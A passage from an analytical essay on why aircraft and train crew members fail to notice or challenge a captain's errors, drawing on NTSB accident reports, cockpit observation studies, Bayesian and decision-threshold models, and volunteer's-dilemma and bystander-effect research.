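Of the ten consecutive entries in the NTSB's list that match this flight, six describe errors by the captain. He set no time limit for preparing the cabin or beginning the approach, assigned nobody to watch the fuel, and did not relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport. He then continued to circle and accepted a heading that took the aircraft away from the runway. He also misread the fuel gauges aloud.

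The other four entries are monitoring failures, two each by the first officer and the flight engineer. Each man did not challenge the decision to keep circling and "failed to express timely concern" about when the fuel would run out. That wording suggests the board thought they were concerned but spoke up too late, or too weakly, to change the captain's plan.

Hints were especially weak here because the captain's central error was failing to connect the quantity of fuel with the minutes needed to reach the runway. If the first officer had only remarked that the fuel was low, the captain would still have had to do the calculation he was already failing to do. A more useful warning would have included the result, for example that they had ten minutes of fuel and were eight minutes from the runway. Such a warning could be quite polite, since the information in it matters as well as how forcefully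 the first officer says it.

Noort and colleagues use a later exchange from the same flight to illustrate their highest listening score. The captain said they couldn't reach Troutdale, a smaller airport nearby. The first officer replied, "We can't make anything." The captain told him to declare a mayday, and the first officer did so at once, reporting that the engines were flaming out.

This exchange is a perfect example of listening. The first officer stated the danger plainly and the captain acted. But by then no action could get the aircraft to a runway. The same flight therefore contains four failures to challenge and an exchange with the best possible listening score, and that score should not be used to play down the failures. The warning that mattered should have come while there was still enough fuel to land.

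Direct warnings can fail too. In August 1993, Kalitta 808, a DC-8, stalled and crashed while approaching the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. The pilots were looking for a strobe light to guide them to the runway. The flight engineer said that they were not getting their airspeed back. He later said more directly, "Watch the, keep your airspeed up", but the captain was still asking where the strobe was.

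The flight engineer noticed the problem and judged it correctly. His second warning was close to a command and named the remedy, as assertiveness training teaches. It did not register with the captain, apparently because the captain was preoccupied with the search for the light, so more courage or better phrasing might not have been enough.

The next step would have been to take over, but a flight engineer sits behind the pilots and has no flying controls. His best remaining option was to get the first officer to act. Monitors also cannot easily tell whether a captain absorbed in one task is impaired. He is still talking and flying, so he does not look incapacitated, but he may not take in a warning at all.

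### National culture and crew training

Hierarchy might explain why some first officers speak less than others. Noort and colleagues tested this with Geert Hofstede's index of power distance, which measures how far people in a country accept inequality as normal or legitimate. They used the score of the country where each airline was registered, because they could not establish the pilots' nationalities.

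Junior crew members spoke up less in countries with high power distance. Where power distance was 50 points higher, about half the scale, the odds that one of their speaking turns contained a warning were about a third lower. Captains, however, raised more concerns in those countries. The two patterns roughly cancelled out, so power distance had no linear effect on the crew as a whole.

The researchers expected captains in these countries to listen less well, and thought this would explain why their juniors stayed silent. They found no evidence for either. Junior members might be holding back because of what they have learned about rank in general, whatever their particular captain is like. Noort and colleagues raise another possibility. If speaking up is a more extreme act in such a cockpit, juniors may save it for dangers that any captain would find hard to ignore. Captains would then respond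 reasonably well to the warnings on the recording, which would not include the concerns that juniors kept to themselves.

National scores are a crude measure of what happens between two people, because crews often include foreigners and captains vary within a country. The sample also excludes transcripts that were not available in English. Such crude measurement could hide a stronger effect of rank, but it does not justify using an airline's nationality to predict how a particular first officer will behave.

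In the early 1980s, airlines began to introduce crew resource management, which trains crew members to question one another. The researchers chose 1981 as the dividing line and therefore expected more safety voice after it, but they found less. Listening improved over the same period. Both changes were concentrated in countries with low power distance.

Noort and colleagues offer two explanations. Captains may have listened better, so crews had less need to repeat warnings. The training may also have prevented the accidents in which speaking up would have worked, which would have kept those flights out of the data. A third possibility is that later transcripts cover more of the flight and contain more routine talk, which would lower the share of turns devoted to warnings even if crews spoke up just as often.

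The improvement in listening is modest evidence that the training works. Airlines did not all introduce it in 1981, and aircraft, procedures and the quality of investigations also changed, so before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of the training from the effects of those changes.

### What accident records leave out

The second explanation is a problem for both studies. When a first officer's warning leads the captain to correct the error and the flight lands safely, there is no accident to investigate. A sample of accidents therefore contains only flights where intervention failed, came too late or could not have helped.

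An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose captains make a dangerous error on 10,000 flights. First officers speak up on 9,000 of them, and one in 1,000 of those flights crashes. They stay silent on the other 1,000, and one in 100 of those crashes, so speaking up cuts the risk of a crash tenfold.

| | Flights | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| First officer speaks | 9,000 | 9 |
| First officer stays silent | 1,000 | 10 |

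In this example, first officers stay silent on one flight in ten. But an investigator who sees only the 19 crashes will find that the first officer spoke up in nearly half of them. The investigator could easily conclude that speaking up makes little difference, and might also conclude that first officers stay silent about half the time.

The NTSB found monitoring failures in 31 of 37 accidents, but it had chosen only accidents in which it had already faulted the crew. If a monitor had caught the decisive error, the flight would probably not have been on the list. The resulting 84% is therefore not an estimate of how often monitors fail in general. The board acknowledged that its data did not allow it to compare successful crews with unsuccessful ones.

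This also limits what the circumstances of the accidents can prove. Of the 32 first officers whose experience the board could establish, 53% were in their first year in that position at the airline. Inexperience may well have made them less willing or able to challenge a captain, but nobody can tell whether 53% is high without knowing what share of first officers on ordinary flights were also in their first year.

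To measure how often intervention succeeds, researchers would need recordings from flights on which a captain made a serious error and everyone landed safely. Airlines guard such recordings closely for commercial and privacy reasons. Accident records are good evidence of how interventions fail, but they cannot show how often interventions succeed, and a low estimate based on them would be unfair to first officers.

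### Which responses help

Data from near misses partly avoid the problem because they include crews that recovered. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) compared 45 transcripts from crashes and near misses to see which responses to a warning helped. They concluded that good responses engage with the warning's content, by acting on it or trying to work out what is going on, while poor ones dismiss the warning or acknowledge it without taking it in.

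Their coding tool divides these into six kinds of response. A listener can act on the concern, decline to act, ask about it, add information, dismiss it, or give it only token attention. Coders who tested the tool on 110 further transcripts reached substantial agreement.

The largest change from the 2021 coding is in how disagreement is scored. The earlier scale gave any negative response the lowest score. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* counts a captain who considers a warning and rejects it for a good reason as having listened well. This is surely right, since a captain who obeyed every warning would also act on first officers' false alarms. But it makes coding harder, because the coder has to judge whether the reason was good, and may find it difficult to be fair knowing that the aircraft crashed.

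Questions can help even when neither person yet knows the answer. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, some staff at the US Northeast Air Defense Sector at first believed that they were in an exercise. One asked whether it was real. The question started a discussion in which they came to think it was an ordinary hijacking, and then recognised a coordinated attack.

Pandolfo and colleagues think that engagement works by giving the team a shared and accurate picture of the danger. If the captain of United 173 had asked how many minutes of fuel were left, the question would have prompted the calculation he had not made. Even a vague warning could then have led to the right decision. The listener therefore shares the burden of mitigated speech, because he or she can ask what a hint means.

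The idea has some support from a larger sample. In the doctoral thesis *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) analysed 412 incidents and found that good listening helped teams regain their grasp of the situation after losing it, and that the outcomes were then less severe. The use of real conversations is a considerable strength, since an earlier review by the same group found that only two of 46 studies of safety listening had observed natural behaviour. The others relied on people's reports of how they listen or on hypothetical situations.

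But this evidence comes from real incidents, in which captains were not randomly assigned to listen well or badly. Time could explain part of the result, because a crew with twenty minutes to solve a problem can ask questions and is also more likely to survive than a crew with ten seconds. A better test would be an experiment that trained only some captains to ask about vague warnings and then gave them all the same emergency.

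The NTSB had already recommended in 1994 that captains should practise receiving challenges as well as giving them. It also wanted first officers to practise in simulators, and suggested that the pilot flying should sometimes make a mistake on purpose so that the first officer would have something to challenge. The board recognised that deliberate errors might teach pilots bad habits, but thought the exercise was worth the risk.

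## Why monitors fail to notice, or doubt what they notice

Practice at challenging a captain helps only a first officer who has noticed the captain's error and believes that it is one. Accident records seldom show whether the first officer did both, but observations of ordinary flights and pilots' own incident reports give a better idea of how often first officers miss an error or doubt that it is one.

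### Sixty ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied what crews do on routine flights. Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedure, however small. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight: 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring, and 314 involved primary procedures such as flying, navigating and setting up the aircraft's systems.

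The monitoring lapses included 211 late or missing callouts and 113 failures to verify something, such as an altitude that the other pilot had just entered. In the other 67, a pilot was not watching the aircraft, often while the autopilot was turning it or levelling it off. Most of the missing callouts were the routine "1,000 feet to go" before an assigned altitude. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, accept that a busy pilot may sometimes be right to skip that callout. But monitoring also tends to lapse when flying gets difficult and errors matter most. In one case they describe, a crew was working hard to steepen a descent after a late clearance, and the monitoring pilot missed the call at 1,000 feet above the airport.

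Only 18% of the deviations were caught and corrected, or even discussed. The rate varied enormously with the kind of deviation.

| Deviation | Number | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Wrong configuration of aircraft systems | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 12 | 6% |
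| Missing verification | 113 | 1 | 1% |

Dismukes and Berman think these differences may reflect how noticeable the consequences are. A wrong autopilot setting can send the aircraft the wrong way, and a controller may question a wrong reply, but a missing verification has no visible effect.

The 18% catch rate sounds worse than it is. Crews probably deviated in well under 1% of the opportunities they had, and in a sample of about half the flights, 89% of deviations had no discernible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Berman also recorded trivial lapses that other researchers may have ignored. Earlier cockpit observations put the share of errors caught at 36%, and a simulator study put it at 63%.

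Only one observer fitted in the cockpit, so nobody could check Berman's observations. He used the direction of the pilots' heads to judge where they were looking. The crews knew he was there, so they may have been more careful than usual. Like the NTSB with its accident records, he could not tell whether a pilot had failed to notice a problem or had decided to keep quiet about it.

### What monitors were doing instead

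Pilots can report what had their attention when their monitoring lapsed. Sumwalt and colleagues coded 200 reports of inadequate monitoring that airline crews sent to NASA between 1992 and 1996. About three-quarters of the lapses began while the aircraft was climbing, descending, approaching to land or about to leave cruise. Programming the flight management computer was the most common competing task, mentioned in 52 reports.

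Heavy workload does not explain all of the lapses. In 40% of the reports, the crew mentioned at most one other flight task. Cockpit alarms helped in only 23 cases, though the researchers had expected them to catch most of the lapses. Crews noticed 100 themselves and controllers noticed 84, with some overlap. In reports that gave the size of an altitude error, the error averaged 1,100 feet by the time anyone noticed, slightly more than the usual vertical separation between aircraft.

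Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt examined 107 reports in which one task had crowded out another. Monitoring made up 69% of the neglected tasks. In 35 incidents, the pilot not flying said that other duties had kept him from watching closely enough to catch his colleague's error in time. The researchers caution that pilots probably report errors that controllers can see more readily than errors visible only inside the cockpit, so these counts do not show the true proportions of different lapses.

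In one of these reports, a captain was talking a newly hired co-pilot through an arrival at Los Angeles. The co-pilot, who was flying, descended 400 feet below the assigned altitude. The captain told him to level off but had not realised that the speed brakes were extended, which slowed the recovery. Explaining the arrival had distracted the captain, who was the monitor in this case and, as the senior pilot, had no reason to fear the co-pilot.

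Airlines can make such lapses more likely. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) describes a first officer who puts off loading take-off data because he is helping the captain follow a complicated taxi route. The captain may notice only that the data are late. Serious errors are also rare, so a monitor can watch carefully for months and find nothing, which leads to boredom and complacency. Pilots can miss faults even when deference plays no part. US Airways instructors began inserting subtle faults into simulator sessions, such as an autopilot that failed to level off, and expected pilots to miss them the first time.

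### Missing actions and slow decline

Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found 75 memory failures by pilots in 1,299 randomly chosen incident reports. They sorted the failures into four themes, one of which was the absence of cues. A monitor has similar difficulty noticing a colleague's omissions, because a forgotten action leaves the cockpit looking as it did before.

A monitor may have little evidence that the person in charge is impaired. In an invented example, a captain is flying an automatic approach, descending at 700 feet a minute, and silently loses consciousness at 2,500 feet while sitting upright. The autopilot keeps the aircraft on the correct path, so every instrument reads normally.

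1. At 2,000 feet, 43 seconds later, the captain should call for the landing gear. He says nothing. The first officer waits, since captains vary in their timing, and then asks about the gear. He gets no answer, but a radio call came in at the same moment, so he assumes that the captain didn't hear and lowers the gear himself.
2. At 1,000 feet the first officer makes the standard callout and again gets no answer. That is the second unanswered remark, and his training tells him to suspect incapacitation. He has about 85 seconds left before the ground.
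3. If he forgets that callout, the next one may come at 500 feet, which leaves about 43 seconds.

The first officer lowered the gear to be helpful, but in doing so he removed the only visible sign that something was wrong. The callout at 1,000 feet tests the captain as well as stating the height, but Berman's notes show that busy crews sometimes leave it out.

In August 2005, both pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 lost consciousness from lack of oxygen while the autopilot flew on. According to Dismukes and Berman, the pressurisation system had been left on manual, and the pilots missed this during their preflight checks and in two later checklists. When the horn that warns of a pressurisation problem sounded in the climb, they apparently took it for a take-off configuration warning, which uses the same horn. After they passed out, the aircraft levelled off at about 34,000 feet and followed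 its programmed course until it ran out of fuel some three hours later and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard. Because both pilots were incapacitated, the accident cannot show how a healthy first officer would have responded. But it does show that people can hear a loud alarm and still misinterpret it when the same sound has a more familiar meaning.

Monitors can also put a slow decline down to ordinary causes, and changes of crew can hide it. Suppose an undiagnosed illness makes a captain's flying a little worse over a year. Each first officer flies with him for a few days, sees one untidy approach and reasonably blames tiredness or lack of practice, so the airline never learns that there is a pattern.

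### Assuming that the captain knows better

A monitor who does notice something may still trust the captain's judgement above his own. Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998), in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled the pilot and the other the copilot. The students rated the pilot higher for competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability. They also thought he would be the better teacher, although teaching is unrelated to flying rank.

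Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1972), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, found that a partner's rank affects how people see themselves. In their study of 180 US Air Force sergeants, those paired with a commissioned officer expected less of their own performance than those paired with a lower-ranking airman.

These experiments suggest that a first officer could lose confidence in a correct observation just because the captain seems untroubled, even without fear of the captain's anger or of what a complaint would do to his career. But the students rated people on paper and the sergeants did a laboratory task, so neither experiment measured how often working pilots discard correct observations. Outside the laboratory, rank is also some evidence of who is right, since captains usually have more experience.

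### When a strong prior outweighs a warning

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and it shows when deferring to the captain is reasonable. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds that the captain is wrong, after a warning sign = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears when the captain is wrong than when he is right. Suppose that captains are wrong in 1% of decisions of some kind. A warning sign appears in 90% of the cases where the captain is wrong and in 5% of those where he is right, so the likelihood ratio is 18. Over 10,000 decisions the first officer would see this:

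| | Warning sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Captain right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The sign appears in nine out of ten errors, but the captain is wrong in only 90 of the 585 cases where it appears, or 15%. A first officer who sees it is correct to conclude that the captain is probably right, but a 15% chance of a dangerous mistake can easily justify questioning the captain.

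The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, called the prior. If the first officer thought the other pilot was wrong 5% of the time, the same sign would raise the probability of error to 49%. So a first officer who lowers his estimate from 5% to 1% merely because the other pilot is a captain cuts his suspicion after the warning by more than two-thirds. The bias that Milanovich and colleagues found could be harmful in this way, since their students had no evidence that the pilot was better.

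A monitor has good reason to defer if the captain's good record comes from similar decisions made in a similar state of health. Twenty good years are strong evidence of a captain's judgement when he is well, but much weaker evidence of his judgement after a small stroke. The monitor also has good reason to defer if the captain probably knows something the monitor does not, such as a clearance the monitor missed while making a cabin announcement.

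A monitor will underestimate the probability of an error if he counts the captain's reputation twice. A first officer might see a low altitude reading, decide that the altimeter must be faulty because the captain would have noticed a real problem, and then remind himself that captains are rarely wrong. If he therefore treats the reading as only twice as likely when the captain has made an error as when he hasn't, instead of 18 times as likely, he will put the probability of error at 2%. The captain's calm may also be poor evidence that nothing is wrong, because he may be calm only because the first officer has said nothing.

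More evidence can overcome a strong prior. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the probability in the example from 15% to 77%. Two readings from the same faulty instrument would not be independent.

The same arithmetic applies to a captain whose health is slowly declining. Suppose that one captain in 1,000 has a serious hidden illness, and that a sick captain is four times as likely as a healthy one to fly an untidy approach. A first officer who sees one such approach should put the chance of illness at about 0.4%, so he is right to blame tiredness. If five first officers each saw one and combined their observations, the chance would be about 50%. That figure is somewhat too high, because a healthy captain with poor technique would also fly untidily every time, but the airline would want to know about poor technique too.

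### The train collision at Goodwell

On the morning of 24 June 2012, two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on near Goodwell, Oklahoma, killing three of the four crew members. The eastbound train should have waited for the westbound one to enter a siding. Instead, it passed three signals at more than 60 mph in clear weather. The first required the crew to slow to 40 mph, the second to slow to 30 mph, and the third to stop.

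According to the NTSB's *Head-On Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains Near Goodwell, Oklahoma* (2013), the engineer driving the eastbound train could not read the signals. He had glaucoma and other eye diseases, and in 2009 he failed his tests for sharpness of vision and colour vision. The railway's medical officer accepted his sharpness of vision after talking to his optometrist, and the engineer then passed a colour test beside the track. Examiners showed him only six of the ten planned signals, and one of the six was unlit. A year later, a specialist's test found severe red-blindness, which would have made red, yellow and green signals all look like shades of yellow.

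The conductor was there partly to prevent this kind of accident. Railway rules required both men to call out every signal to each other. If the engineer did not comply with a signal, the conductor had to remind him and, if necessary, pull the emergency brake. Somebody applied the emergency brakes about eight seconds before impact.

The NTSB thought it unlikely that a conductor with nine years' experience saw three successive signals, the last of them red, and chose to do nothing. It thought he much more likely did not observe them during the nearly five minutes before the collision. Fear of authority is unlikely to explain his inaction, since the rules put the conductor in charge of the train. Deference to the engineer's skill is only slightly more plausible. A conductor might trust an experienced engineer over his own reading of one doubtful signal, but three in a row, ending in red, would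 outweigh almost any such trust.

No one knows why he did not look. The fire destroyed the recorders in the leading locomotives and made autopsies and toxicology tests impossible. Both men had worked irregular hours that week, but the NTSB could not establish whether fatigue played a part. It concluded that the conductor was "disengaged" for undetermined reasons.

The engineer's driving would not have alerted him unless he was also looking at the signals. The engineer kept adjusting the throttle and brakes to hold the train near the speed limit, as he would have done if the signals had been green, and a witness heard the horn at a crossing a few miles earlier.

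The engineer had also kept driving for almost two years after the test that found him red-blind. Other conductors may have unknowingly told him the signal's color by promptly calling out "red," which would have prevented accidents but also hidden his decline.

The NTSB thought that training in crew resource management would probably have improved the two men's coordination. It might have, if it had got them into the habit of calling signals, but assertiveness training would not have helped a conductor who was not looking.

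### How much failure needs no fear

In the cockpit observations, first officers who were monitoring caught 12.1% of the deviations that captains made while flying, and captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of those that first officers made. Rank probably contributes to this large gap. But captains, who had no superior in the cockpit to fear, still let 72% of deviations pass. If first officers had done as well as captains, roughly four-fifths of the 88% they let pass would still have got past them.

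Fear of reprisal does not explain all of the remaining fifth. Some of it may come from deference to presumed expertise, and some from captains being better at spotting errors because they have more experience. Captains also probably let some of their 72% pass deliberately. Dismukes and Berman point out that a captain who corrects every small slip will seem to be micromanaging, which discourages open communication. The estimate therefore shows that most uncaught deviations can be explained without fear, but not that inattention caused them all.

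It also covers mostly minor lapses and may not hold for serious ones. On eight of the approaches Berman observed, the crew continued the approach even though the aircraft was still not properly stabilised at the point where airline rules required them to abandon the landing. Inattention is a weaker explanation in these cases, because both pilots had the speed and descent rate in front of them and had reason to watch closely.

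## When intervening is worth its cost

A first officer who sees that an approach is too fast can still have reasons to keep quiet. The captain may be about to correct the speed, a needless challenge may disrupt the landing, and they have to fly together again tomorrow. We can use a simple decision model to check how much silence such reasons would justify. The model assumes that the monitor weighs the consequences calmly, which real monitors often don't do, but it helps separate explanations of silence that make sense from those that don't.

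### A threshold for acting

The model needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that the principal has failed.
- L is the loss if the principal has failed and nobody puts it right.
- q is the chance that intervening averts that loss.
- F is the harm that a false alarm does to the operation.
- C is the intervention cost, which the monitor pays personally whether or not the principal was wrong.

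A monitor who stays silent faces an expected loss of pL. A monitor who intervenes still suffers the loss if the principal has failed and the intervention doesn't work, which adds p(1 − q)L. If the principal was right, the intervention does harm F, and the monitor pays C in every case. Intervening is therefore better when

pL > p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)F + C

Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides leaves pqL > (1 − p)F + C. Collecting the terms in p gives the intervention threshold, p*, above which the monitor should act:

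p* = (F + C) / (qL + F)

Suppose the loss is 1,000, intervening works nine times in ten, and a false alarm causes a harm of 20. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. If the monitor faces no personal penalty for intervening, the threshold is 20/920, or about 2%. Intervening at that threshold would still be worthwhile, even though 45 out of every 46 interventions would be false alarms.

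Now suppose the monitor personally loses 200 by intervening. The threshold rises to 220/920, or about 24%, although the danger to everyone else is unchanged. When the chance that the captain is wrong is between 2% and 24%, staying silent is reasonable for the monitor but bad for the passengers. The earlier example of a first officer who saw one good warning sign falls in this range, with a 15% chance that the captain was wrong. A machine monitor has no career to protect, so its C could be zero. AI researchers have a related model, the off-switch game, for a machine that must decide whether to defer to a person.

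Rewarding monitors who turn out to be right has less effect than one might hope. If the monitor loses 200 only when an intervention is needless, the threshold is 220/1,120, still about 20%. Most interventions at such probabilities are needless, so the monitor expects to lose the 200 most of the time.

Asking a question is worthwhile at a much lower p than taking over. Suppose a question works half the time, does a harm of 1 if it was unnecessary, and does a harm of 5 to the monitor either way. The monitor should ask it once p passes 6/501, or about 1.2%. With these numbers, asking remains better than taking over until p reaches about 51%, when the takeover's better chance of success outweighs its greater harm. The answer, or the lack of one, also helps the monitor estimate p.

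### The price of waiting

In an emergency, p and q both change by the second. Waiting usually gives the monitor better evidence, because he sees whether the captain corrects the deviation, but it also leaves less time for an intervention to work. If delay cuts q from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold for a monitor with a personal cost of 200 rises to 220/320, or about 69%. At a q of 0.2 it reaches 100%, and the monitor has nothing to gain by acting even if he is certain the captain is wrong.

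The threshold for intervening can therefore stay above the monitor's level of suspicion even as the evidence grows. The table shows an invented example of an approach during which the monitor becomes steadily more suspicious while the chance of a rescue shrinks.

| Moment | Probability of failure | Chance that intervening works | Threshold if C = 200 | Threshold if C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deviation | 15% | 0.9 | 24% | 2% |
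| Deviation continues | 40% | 0.5 | 42% | 4% |
| Captain does not respond | 65% | 0.3 | 69% | 6% |
| Ground is close | 90% | 0.2 | 100% | 9% |

A monitor with a personal cost of 200 goes from mild suspicion to near certainty without ever acting. With no personal cost, he would have acted at the first deviation. The outcome depends heavily on the numbers, since slightly faster evidence would have led him to act even at a cost of 200. But he need not be foolish or indifferent to fail to act.

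Delay also does harm when the monitor eventually acts. In the previous section's example of 10,000 decisions by captains, a warning sign appeared 585 times, and the captain was wrong in 90 of those cases. Suppose each of the 90 errors would cause a disaster if nobody stopped it. One monitor acts on the first sign, while q is 0.9. Another waits for a second, independent sign of the same quality, by which time q is 0.3.

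| | Acts on the first sign | Waits for a second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 585 | 106 |
| False alarms | 495 | 25 |
| Disasters averted | 81 | 24 |

Waiting prevents 95% of the false alarms and 70% of the rescues. With the values above, the lost rescues outweigh the avoided false alarms by about six to one. But a monitor who loses 200 each time he intervenes will still prefer to wait, because he will intervene far less often.

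How bad this is depends on how fast q falls. During cruise, a first officer can spend a minute asking questions and lose almost nothing, but at 500 feet on a normal approach he has less than a minute before touchdown.

### The co-pilot's own life

The model can be used to test the popular explanation that first officers stay silent because they fear for their careers or dread a scene. For a co-pilot, L includes his own death. If he counts the harm of intervening as 200 and the harm of a crash as 1,000, he would accept a one-in-five chance of dying to avoid intervening.

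Suppose a first officer believes there is a 50% chance that the captain is flying into the ground, and that taking over would work 90% of the time. Staying silent then raises his chance of dying by 45 percentage points. Most people would probably consider a reprimand, or even losing their job, far less bad than that. So personal repercussions alone are a poor explanation for silence when the monitor knows he is in serious danger.

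Fear of speaking up can still explain a co-pilot's silence if he underestimates p, the chance of a fatal error. If he puts it at 1%, he thinks silence adds only 0.9 percentage points to his risk of dying, and a fairly modest fear can outweigh that. He may sincerely believe the 1% figure because he trusts an experienced captain over his own reading of the instruments. Recognising the error too late can also explain his silence, even if he has no fear of speaking up. If he realises what is happening five seconds before impact, q, the chance that speaking up would prevent the crash, is already close to zero.

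The 1979 commuter crash, which Foushee blamed on intimidation, can be read this way. If the probationary first officer valued his job at 20 on the same scale, intervening would have been worthwhile once he put the chance of incapacitation above 40/920, or about 4%. Fear for his job could have kept him quiet if he thought the chance was lower, and he had some reason to think so, because the captain habitually didn't answer people. But that fear could hardly have kept him quiet if he thought the captain was probably unconscious, so his silence may well have required both intimidation and misjudgement of the captain's condition.

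Fear can also lower p directly, because people sometimes avoid believing what they don't want to be true. *Groupthink*, Bénabou's theoretical paper on organisations and markets, models people whose present feelings depend on what they expect to happen, and who can choose how to interpret bad news. In the model, denial is contagious when it harms others. A colleague who ignores a danger makes everyone's prospects worse, which makes the danger more painful to face, so others start to ignore it too. A first officer beside a captain who disregards warnings is in a similar position, but the model isn't evidence that first officers respond this way.

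Or the co-pilot may not weigh the downsides at all, since the obedience experiments suggest that people can defer to authority even when they believe it is wrong.

The personal downside of challenging a captain explains the United simulator crashes better than it explains actual crashes. A first officer in a simulator can still offend a real captain by speaking up, but is in no danger of dying by staying silent.

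A personal cost also raises the threshold more when the danger falls on somebody else. If a junior anaesthetist thinks the senior one is making a mistake, and she gives harm to the patient a tenth of the weight she gives harm to herself, L drops from 1,000 to 100 and F from 20 to 2. A personal cost of 20 then gives a threshold of 22/92, or about 24%. A co-pilot with the same personal cost, whose own life is at stake, would act at 4%.

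### Several monitors and the volunteer's dilemma

An operating theatre has more than one person who could object, as did older cockpits, which carried a flight engineer. Each may hope that somebody else will take on the burden of speaking up. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this as a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group. Everyone would rather someone else volunteered, but if nobody does, they all lose. Diekmann linked the result to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's term for the way a duty to help seems to weaken when many people share it.

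Suppose n monitors decide at the same time, without talking, whether to intervene. Each monitor gains b if anyone acts, and any monitor who acts loses c. Let v be the probability that each monitor acts. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) gives the following solution to this game.

1. A monitor who acts gets b − c for certain.
2. A monitor who holds back gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 acts, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − v)^(n − 1).
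3. In the mixed equilibrium, everyone uses the same v and nobody can gain by changing it. The two options must then be worth the same, so b − c = b[1 − (1 − v)^(n − 1)].
4. This simplifies to (1 − v)^(n − 1) = c/b, which gives v = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).
5. The probability that nobody acts is (1 − v)^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

This example uses the same numbers as the single-monitor example. Suppose everyone knows that the principal has failed. Intervening is then worth qL, or 900, and costs 200.

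| Number of monitors | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 78% | 5% |
| 10 | 15% | 19% |

Ten monitors are almost four times as likely as two to let the failure pass, even though ten people have more chances to act. A monitor is willing to hold back only if he is confident enough that someone else will act, and how confident he must be depends only on c/b. With these numbers, the chance that all the others stay silent must be 22%, however many monitors there are. The chance that he stays silent too rises with the size of the group, so the overall risk climbs from 5% with two monitors towards 22%.

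The game also has equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers and everybody else correctly relies on that person. Strangers choosing simultaneously have no way to settle on one of these, but a crew can have a procedure that assigns one person to speak, and then group size no longer matters.

The NTSB faulted both the first officer and the flight engineer of United 173 for not voicing concern about the fuel soon enough. The game would predict this if each was leaving it to the other to speak up, but both may have deferred to the captain, as either might have done alone.

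Two people who object together may also each suffer less for it than one who objects alone. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a cost of volunteering that falls exponentially as more people volunteer. If the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to succeed. A captain who might easily resent one subordinate's objection will find it harder to dismiss the same objection from two.

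### What volunteers do in experiments

People don't follow the mixed equilibrium very closely. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran the game with groups of two to twelve. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew, while the theory predicts that it should rise. Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who volunteers even when he calculates that he shouldn't.

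Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups, having 648 people each make a single decision with a benefit of €10 and a cost of €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, 20% in groups of 15, and 21% in a group of 103, where the equilibrium rate is below 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. She had just one group of about 40 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the finding that very large groups get a volunteer is less certain than the individual rates.

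The timing of a monitor's intervention also matters. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Kopányi-Peuker reviews, groups of three had two minutes in which any one member could make an investment that benefited all three. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those, the volunteer came forward only in the last moments. Waiting did not reduce the payoff in the experiment, whereas a monitor who takes over with only a second to spare usually achieves nothing.

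Volunteering for money might also be a poor guide to volunteering at work. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people on an online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech. After the first batch, each worker could volunteer to rate a second. If anyone in the team did, every member received a bonus of €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 people. Most had noticed the team's size, since about 93% could recall it correctly afterwards.

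In a further experiment, workers were told that their decision had no importance beyond the money, and volunteering then did depend on team size. People who believed that a job mattered seem to have thought less about how many others might do it when deciding whether to volunteer. This is encouraging, since monitoring a captain or a surgeon surely matters more than rating comments. But volunteering in these experiments took only a few minutes' work and offended nobody.

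### Bystanders in laboratories and on the street

Psychologists have studied the same problem for longer, as the bystander effect. The usual starting point is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that about 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Later research found no evidence for so many inactive witnesses, but the story had already prompted Darley and Latané's experiments. In one, participants heard an actor apparently having a seizure, and were less likely to report it if they thought more people were present.

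*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants. People helped less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The reduction was smaller when the situation looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when the risk to the helper was physical. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more agitated and readier to act.

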